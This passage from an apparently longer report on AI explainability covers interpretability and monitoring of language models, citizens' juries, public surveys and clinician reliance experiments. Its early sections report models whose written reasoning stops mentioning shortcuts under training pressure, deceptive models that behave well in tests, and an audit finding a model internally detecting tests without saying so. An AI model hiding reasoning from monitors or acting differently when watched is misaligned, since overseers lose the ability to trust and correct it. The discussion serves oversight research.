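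The passage also describes a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and did not lead to a production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts and remained useful to a monitor.

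If a customer scores a language model's explanations on how reasonable they sound, and the supplier trains the model to improve that score, the explanations may become more reassuring and less accurate. The customer's interpretability requirement should instead be based on how well the explanations match what the model did, as in the cue test.

The same risk affects systems designed to explain things well. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts, and proposes using language models to answer "Why does this make sense?" rather than "How did the algorithm decide?" A nurse who sees that kidney function added 0.15 to a dosage score may well prefer a clinical reason for the dose. But a language model could supply a sound clinical reason for a dose that another system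 had recommended because of a data error. Meske and colleagues recognise that faithfulness and responsibility remain open questions. A hospital could use such a tool safely only if it labelled the text as medical background and separately recorded what had produced the recommendation.

### Requirements based on capability

Developers can't assess every use of a general-purpose model, so they assess what the model can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows this approach. Its main assessments cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It has no separate assessment for banking or social care.

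This is a reasonable way to look for catastrophic risks, because a dangerous ability is a concern whichever customer has access to it. But it does little for the tenant, because a model that cannot help build a weapon can still misread her payslip. Similarly, a developer that finds no sign of deception in its model learns nothing about her claim.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for looking inside the most capable models in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers could not reliably detect deception from a model's behaviour alone, because a deceptive model might behave well during tests. He wanted the equivalent of a brain scan for models, and expected such scans to become a key part of testing and releasing the most capable ones.

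The methods he described address the problem that a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so its activity means little on its own. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of units, called features, that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Researchers had also begun to trace circuits, which are chains of features. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped activate one for Austin.

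Written reasoning lacks this kind of evidence, which comes from the computation itself. But researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and a model probably has millions. Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also noted that the law barred opaque models from some uses, such as mortgage assessments, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

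### Whether inspection decides a release

Anthropic has since used inspection in at least one audit before a release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal state into ordinary language. One language model describes the internal state, and another tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction as close to the original state as possible, so the description has to contain information about that state.

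When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it had detected a test, although its output did not mention one. This matters to a release decision because a model that detects a test may behave differently in real use. The method's training does not directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods, as any team should with a post hoc explanation.

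The audit shows that inspection can inform a release decision, but not that a model must pass an inspection before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the results as case studies rather than as a test with a pass mark. A lasting requirement to pass an inspection would probably belong in a document like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and brought three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, so the company could change such a requirement even if the policy contained one.

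OpenAI measured a decline in Astra's monitorability, published the result and released the model anyway. Google also released Gemini 4 Argon after describing it as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although it found the model's written reasoning legible and informative. These findings concern written reasoning rather than model internals, but they suggest that developers treat interpretability as one consideration among several. There is no clear public example of a developer requiring a particular level of interpretability before release.

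Comparisons with earlier models can also make a result look better than it is. Google assessed Argon as no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, after allowing for length. A model that is better at this could hide more from a monitor, though it would not necessarily do so. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, which nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist. A fixed limit would be more informative than a comparison with the previous model.

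### Since Amodei's essay

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team was focusing on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that is not mentioned in a model's output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

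Anthropic can still hold to Amodei's goal for 2027 despite this, since a team could detect most problems without understanding the whole model. But inspection is now more urgent. In 2025, researchers could hope to read a model's written reasoning while they developed better tools. Lindsey now says that this reasoning is becoming less reliable, and gives that as a reason to improve and deploy methods that examine a model's internal activity.

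In his 2025 essay, Amodei opposed a legal requirement for such scans because the methods were too new for a law to specify. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, and expected this to encourage a "race to the top". Astra is an early test of that idea. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's disclosure attracted considerable scrutiny but did not stop the release, and suggest that reputational pressure may not be enough. They still favour disclosure, because without it outsiders might learn of a decline only after monitoring had failed.

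In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

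## Whether higher stakes call for more explanation: juries, surveys and experiments

Canada's impact levels, the EU's list of high-risk uses and the ACPR's scale all tend to require more explanation as the possible harm grows. That makes sense if people want reasons most when a decision is serious, or if explanations help prevent serious mistakes. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found them less straightforward than the schemes imply.

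### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The 36 jurors heard evidence from experts, questioned them and deliberated before voting. The ICO co-commissioned the juries and drew on them for its contextual factors. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the jurors voted and why.

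The organisers chose 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants, so that together they roughly matched England's population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. One expert argued for accuracy. Another, Alan Winfield, who also worked on the IEEE transparency standard, argued for explanations. The jurors then compared three imaginary systems:

- System A, a set of expert rules, is right 75% of the time and can explain every step.
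- System B, a random forest, is right 85% of the time and can name the facts that mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C, a deep learning model, is right 95% of the time and gives no explanation.

The jurors chose a system for each of four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. They also rated how important it was for the individual to receive an explanation.

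| Use | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Offender selection | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

The size of the possible harm doesn't account for these votes. A bad kidney match and a wrongful prosecution can both ruin a life, yet 33 jurors chose the unexplained system for kidneys and only eight chose it for offenders. Missing out on a job interview is usually less serious than an undiagnosed stroke, but more than twice as many jurors thought the job applicant should get an explanation.

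The jurors' reasons mostly concerned what someone could do with an explanation. A rejected applicant could improve her next application or challenge the decision, and an offender could learn what to change, but a stroke patient needs treatment quickly. Jurors also thought the data used for hiring and policing were more likely to be biased than medical data, and no one raised bias as a concern in the stroke scenario. For recruitment, they put little weight on accuracy because they doubted there was one best person for a job.

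Jurors' expectations of human decision-makers mattered too. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) records that only one juror wanted AI decisions explained in contexts where a human would not normally explain them. Nobody thought an explanation was necessary in every context. These answers fit Leslie's advice to consider domain norms better than they fit a scale based on harm alone.

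One juror compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. But that comparison only considers the patient who gets the kidney, and a patient whom the system passed over has good reason to ask why. When the ICO and the Turing Institute showed the results to people from industry, some similarly doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

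The choice of systems also favoured accuracy. System A makes 20 more mistakes than System C in every 100 decisions, a far larger gap than Rudin found between algorithms in her work on New York's electrical grid. The jurors never voted on systems that differed by only one or two percentage points. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge that some experts consider the trade-off between accuracy and explanation a false dichotomy, and that the juries may have heard too much about accuracy and too little about how such systems fail.

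The healthcare scenarios were also not quite comparable with the others. The witnesses on healthcare included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while the witnesses on recruitment and policing were people who might use the systems. Groups of 18 can also differ by chance. On recruitment, 14 of the Coventry jurors chose System B, but the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems.

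Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider setting rules for each domain instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation in all circumstances. The votes are reasonable evidence about which system a health service should buy, but weaker evidence for removing an individual's right to ask for an explanation, since 13 of the 36 jurors thought a kidney patient should get one even though almost all of them preferred the system that could not give one.

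### Surveys in the United States and Britain

Surveys can vary the stakes while keeping the use the same, which the juries could not do. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the two countries. In the first four, participants rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable or understandable, even if it was accurate, so they did not have to give anything up to get an explanation.

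In the first study, 170 Americans rated 20 uses on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that made the decision and systems that only recommended one, which supports Canada's choice to cover both.

The researchers then surveyed 258 Americans and 246 Britons, chosen to be representative by age, gender and race. Americans rated interpretability 1.49 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and the difference was 1.52 points among Britons. Both groups also rated interpretability more important when a system allocated something scarce, by 0.58 points among Americans and 0.57 among Britons.

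Scarce things such as jobs and medical treatment also tend to be important. To separate scarcity from stakes, Nussberger and colleagues showed 84 Americans five uses of AI, each in four versions. The uses included allocating vaccines and prioritising passengers on standby for a flight. Higher stakes and greater scarcity each made people value interpretability more. Scarcity isn't among the ICO's five factors, although someone who misses out will want to know why another person was chosen.

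So far the results support tiered schemes. The next studies added accuracy as a factor. When 261 people rated systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, they valued interpretability only slightly less in the more accurate ones. As in the earlier studies, they didn't have to give anything up for interpretability.

In two further studies, participants had to trade explainability against accuracy. They moved a slider between a "completely accurate" system that was "not at all explainable" and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and they did so more strongly when the stakes were higher or the resource was scarcer. The table gives standardised effect sizes, which account for the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

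| Change in the scenario | Rating interpretability alone (84 people) | Trade-off, each person saw every version (112 people) | Trade-off, each person saw one version (1,344 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | 0.33 towards interpretability | 0.12 towards accuracy | 0.06 towards accuracy |
| Greater scarcity | 0.19 towards interpretability | 0.09 towards accuracy | 0.03 towards accuracy |

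These answers are consistent. When more is at stake, people want both a better explanation and fewer mistakes, but if they can't have both, they slightly prefer fewer mistakes. Beaudouin and colleagues likewise argued that losing accuracy does more damage when each mistake is worse.

But the reversal is tiny. Nussberger and colleagues describe the effects in the largest study as "extremely small", and the one for scarcity could be zero. These effects are too small to show that the public rejects explanations for serious decisions. The overall lean towards accuracy is better established, though the slider made it likely, because a system that is not at all accurate is useless. Given that, it is surprising that people did not lean much further. The researchers add that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it more attractive.

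How the question is asked matters with professionals too. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians weren't asked to accept lower accuracy in return. A team that wants to know what its own users or applicants prefer should describe the actual alternatives, including how many more mistakes the readable model would make.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

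An explanation can prevent harm during a decision only if the person using the system acts differently because of it. She should follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. For a yes-or-no decision, the share of correct final decisions is:

p × r + (1 − p) × s

Here p is how often the system is right, r is how often she follows correct advice, and s is how often she overrules wrong advice.

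Suppose a system is right in 85 of 100 cases, and a doctor follows 95% of its correct advice and overrules 40% of its errors. She makes the right decision 86.75% of the time. If the hospital adds persuasive explanations, she might follow 99% of the correct advice but overrule only 20% of the errors. Her accuracy rises to 87.15%, but she accepts 12 of the system's 15 errors instead of 9. If those errors are the dangerous ones, patients are worse off.

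*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known trial to test clinicians with wrong AI advice. The researchers gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from models that were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

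| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 points |
| Standard prediction with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, but this gain was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible. But a hospital could not rely on explanations of this kind to protect patients from a biased model. The clinicians were judging written cases rather than treating patients, and they might have been more careful or more rushed at a bedside.

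A more recent review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a highlighted image to explain it. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the explanation added no significant gain. Because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in order, practice may also account for some of the improvement.

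Another of the eight studies, with 118 participants, found that counterfactual explanations produced more understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME and another method. None of the participants was a medical expert. Trust and satisfaction also do not show that someone will make better decisions, since a person can be satisfied with an explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

Some studies with favourable results also leave out the most important cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. It can therefore show a change in the formula's r but provides no evidence about s. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers shuffled the reasons attached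 to an insulin recommendation, had experts remove any that were accidentally plausible, and gave the faulty explanations to clinicians without warning them. The test covered only ten cases, but other teams could use this method to find out whether people read explanations critically.

### Why a more accurate system can produce worse decisions

The jurors and survey participants compared systems as if the final decision would be as accurate as the system. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews experiments in which the accuracy of the final decision differed from that of the system.

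In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They judged 53.9% of the reviews correctly, slightly below the 55.5% that people achieved without help.

Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake in an experiment with 181 participants. Those given an 85% accurate system assessed candidates less well than those given a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they saw less need to check the better system. A juror who chose System C for its accuracy might therefore not have got more accurate hiring decisions if a recruiter still had the final say.

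Buijsman argues that explanations could help with both problems, by giving people grounds to accept good advice and making bad advice easier to spot. He admits that most tests do not support this. Showing people the most important inputs, or a counterfactual, has made little or no difference to how well they judged when to rely on a system. The explanations in these experiments also failed to help people predict what the system would do next. He concludes that current methods don't provide understanding, so the tests are weak evidence of what understanding would achieve.

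That is a fair defence of explanation in principle, but a hospital can buy only methods that exist. A few studies are more useful to a designer. In them, explanations reduced over-reliance because researchers had designed them to make the system's answer easier to check. The graph in the Norwegian clinic had the same purpose. In another study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers kept relying on it after it became less accurate, and their results got worse. Those who saw explanations had relied on it less from the start.

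A longer explanation does not necessarily make a serious decision safer. Explanation requirements for a clinician or caseworker should specify which errors that person has to catch, and the team should test whether the explanation helps them do so.

### The person who is not in the experiment

Every experiment described so far measured the person using the system, and none tested whether a patient, job applicant or tenant could use an explanation to get a wrong decision changed.

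An explanation can help the person affected by a decision even when it doesn't help the person making it. Suppose a council's system recommends stopping a tenant's housing benefit because her income rose in March. The caseworker finds this reason convincing and accepts the recommendation. By the measure used in reliance experiments, the explanation has achieved nothing. But when the tenant reads the same reason in her letter, she can reply that the March payment was a one-off refund, which the caseworker had no way of knowing. A trial that finds no benefit for caseworkers is therefore no reason to remove explanations from the council's letters.

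An explanation that helps a radiologist find more tumours may be no use to a patient who wants to know why her treatment was delayed. Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that many disputes about explanation arise because each side has only one of these people in mind. In his account, explanations support the autonomy of the person who makes the decision and give the person affected a sound basis for trusting it.

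Buijsman adds that someone can accept all the facts used in a decision and still dispute the reasoning. Published error rates or a description of the training data would not let them dispute it. He also draws on philosophers who argue that people have a right to shape their own lives and speak up for their interests. On that view, explanations would matter even if they never improved results, so experiments on reliance could not refute it.

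Researchers could still measure whether explanations help people contest decisions. A benefits agency could randomly assign refused applicants to receive either a letter with detailed reasons or a standard letter. Independent experts would review all the refusals to identify the wrong ones. The agency could then compare how many wrong refusals each group got overturned and how many correct ones each group appealed.

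Such a trial would probably find that explanations help most when a mistake can still be corrected, as when a lender can reconsider a loan. The damage from an untreated stroke can't be reversed, which may be part of why the jurors wanted more explanation for job applicants than for stroke patients. This is another reason that harm alone is a poor guide to how much people need to know about decisions made about them.

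### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, doubts that explanations can serve their purpose even when people most want them. He starts from the view that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who makes it. His daughter has to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly starts dancing. Likewise, a bank should explain why it refused a loan, but nobody needs reasons for a move in a board game.

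This much is compatible with risk tiers. His main objection concerns the serious decisions, and it runs in four steps:

1. A decision such as refusing a loan has to rest on acceptable considerations.
2. An explanation from a machine learning model is useful only if someone can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. Savings and rent are acceptable, while height and the skin colour of the applicant's neighbours are not.
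3. Anyone who can tell this already knows which considerations should count.
4. She could therefore write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

Robbins concludes that organisations should use machine learning only for decisions that don't require an explanation. He includes identifying moles that might be cancerous among these. A doctor often can't say exactly what makes a mole look malignant, and a biopsy will show whether it is.

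In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) rejects the last step. People can often recognise a good reason without being able to write the rule behind it. Most people can tell whether someone is driving well and for the right reasons, but couldn't write a program that drives. Engineers turned to machine learning because such rules proved hard to write.

Driving is a favourable example for Buijsman because loan officers can list the relevant facts much more easily than drivers can. But even with a complete list, a lender would know only that facts such as savings and rent should count, not how much each should count or where to set the limit.

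Robbins's argument also overlooks models that learn from data and remain readable. CORELS learns rules and an additive model learns curves, and a person can inspect either and remove anything unacceptable. The catch-22 therefore applies at most to opaque models. A reviewer also doesn't need a full list of good reasons to spot a bad one, since she could reject height as a factor in a loan decision without having decided everything that should count.

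### Checking the result instead of the reasons

Robbins's later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), criticizes post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP more directly. It separates outputs that someone can verify from those that nobody can. A biopsy can confirm that a mole is cancerous, so the doctor gains nothing ethically from knowing why the software flagged it. But when software picks someone for a job, nobody can confirm that the person was the best choice, because a rejected candidate might have done better. In that case the reasons are what matters, and post hoc methods provide only guesses at them. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to work out why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members.

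He accepts that such guesses can give scientists ideas to test. But he thinks they have no ethical value, partly because a model may use a combination of innocent-looking facts as a proxy for race without any explanation revealing it. He recommends avoiding black-box models whenever interpretability is a requirement, a position close to Rudin's.

In the mole example, doctors take a biopsy when the software flags a mole. But if it wrongly calls a cancer harmless, there may be no biopsy and nobody will learn of the mistake, which weakens the example. Robbins himself reported in 2019 that such software performed poorly on dark skin, so the patients it fails are the least likely to benefit from verification. Testing it on more patients with dark skin would probably help them more than explaining each result. The example therefore still doesn't show that they need explanations, but it does show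 that an output can go unverified even when there is a way to verify it.

Robbins also underestimates how much people can know about a post hoc explanation. Engineers can test one against the model's behaviour, as the licensing agency could with LIME. Many methods will fail, which is a reason to require the tests. An explanation that passes can help a reviewer reject some bad decisions, even if not all of them.

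His view of low-risk uses has a similar gap. In 2019 he argued that software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest could not cause harm, because a call it missed would have been missed anyway. In a footnote he mentions a colleague's concern that operators might stop suspecting a cardiac arrest unless the software raised an alert. This concern seems realistic, since the recruiters checked less when their system was better.

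### Justifying the decision or changing the system's role

Robbins's focus on decisions has led others to ask whether an organisation could justify a decision without explaining the model. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that make the act right. A post hoc method is supposed to supply the first kind of reason but at best supplies the second. They propose no longer claiming that it supplies the first. They think people can trust a model without understanding it if the model is reliable and its benefits and harms are distributed in an ethically acceptable way.

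They give the example of a simple, open algorithm for allocating donated organs that uses sensible medical factors but also lowers a patient's chances if she drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, even though everyone could understand it. By contrast, a hospital could defend a complex allocation system by showing that it saves more lives and treats groups of patients fairly. This resembles London's argument about accuracy in medicine but adds fairness.

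A justification of how the system distributes organs overall may be enough for a regulator, but a patient needs to know which facts the hospital used in her case, even if she accepts the system as a whole. A system can distribute organs fairly and still be mistaken about a patient whose file contains the wrong blood test.

Cheon offers a less absolute rule. He treats explanation as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something more important outweighs it. Better diagnosis or the need to act at once might outweigh it. He says the trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it. The two juries are an example of how to find out whether they do. Their answers suggest that patients might accept an opaque diagnostic system, while offenders would object to an opaque system that decides who is prosecuted.

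Buijsman (2026) proposes changing what the system does. He would avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, because the human must then check an answer she can't explain. An opaque system may still help in another role if the person in charge can explain the decision without referring to the system. For example, a council's system could search a tenant's file for relevant documents instead of recommending whether to stop the tenant's benefit. The caseworker would read the documents, decide and give her own reasons.

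This would satisfy much of what Robbins asks for without giving up machine learning, but the system would still influence decisions. If the search missed a letter showing that the tenant had lost her job, the caseworker could explain a wrong decision fully and honestly. The council would need to search a sample of files by hand to learn how often that happens, and tell tenants which documents the caseworker had read so that they could point out what was missing.
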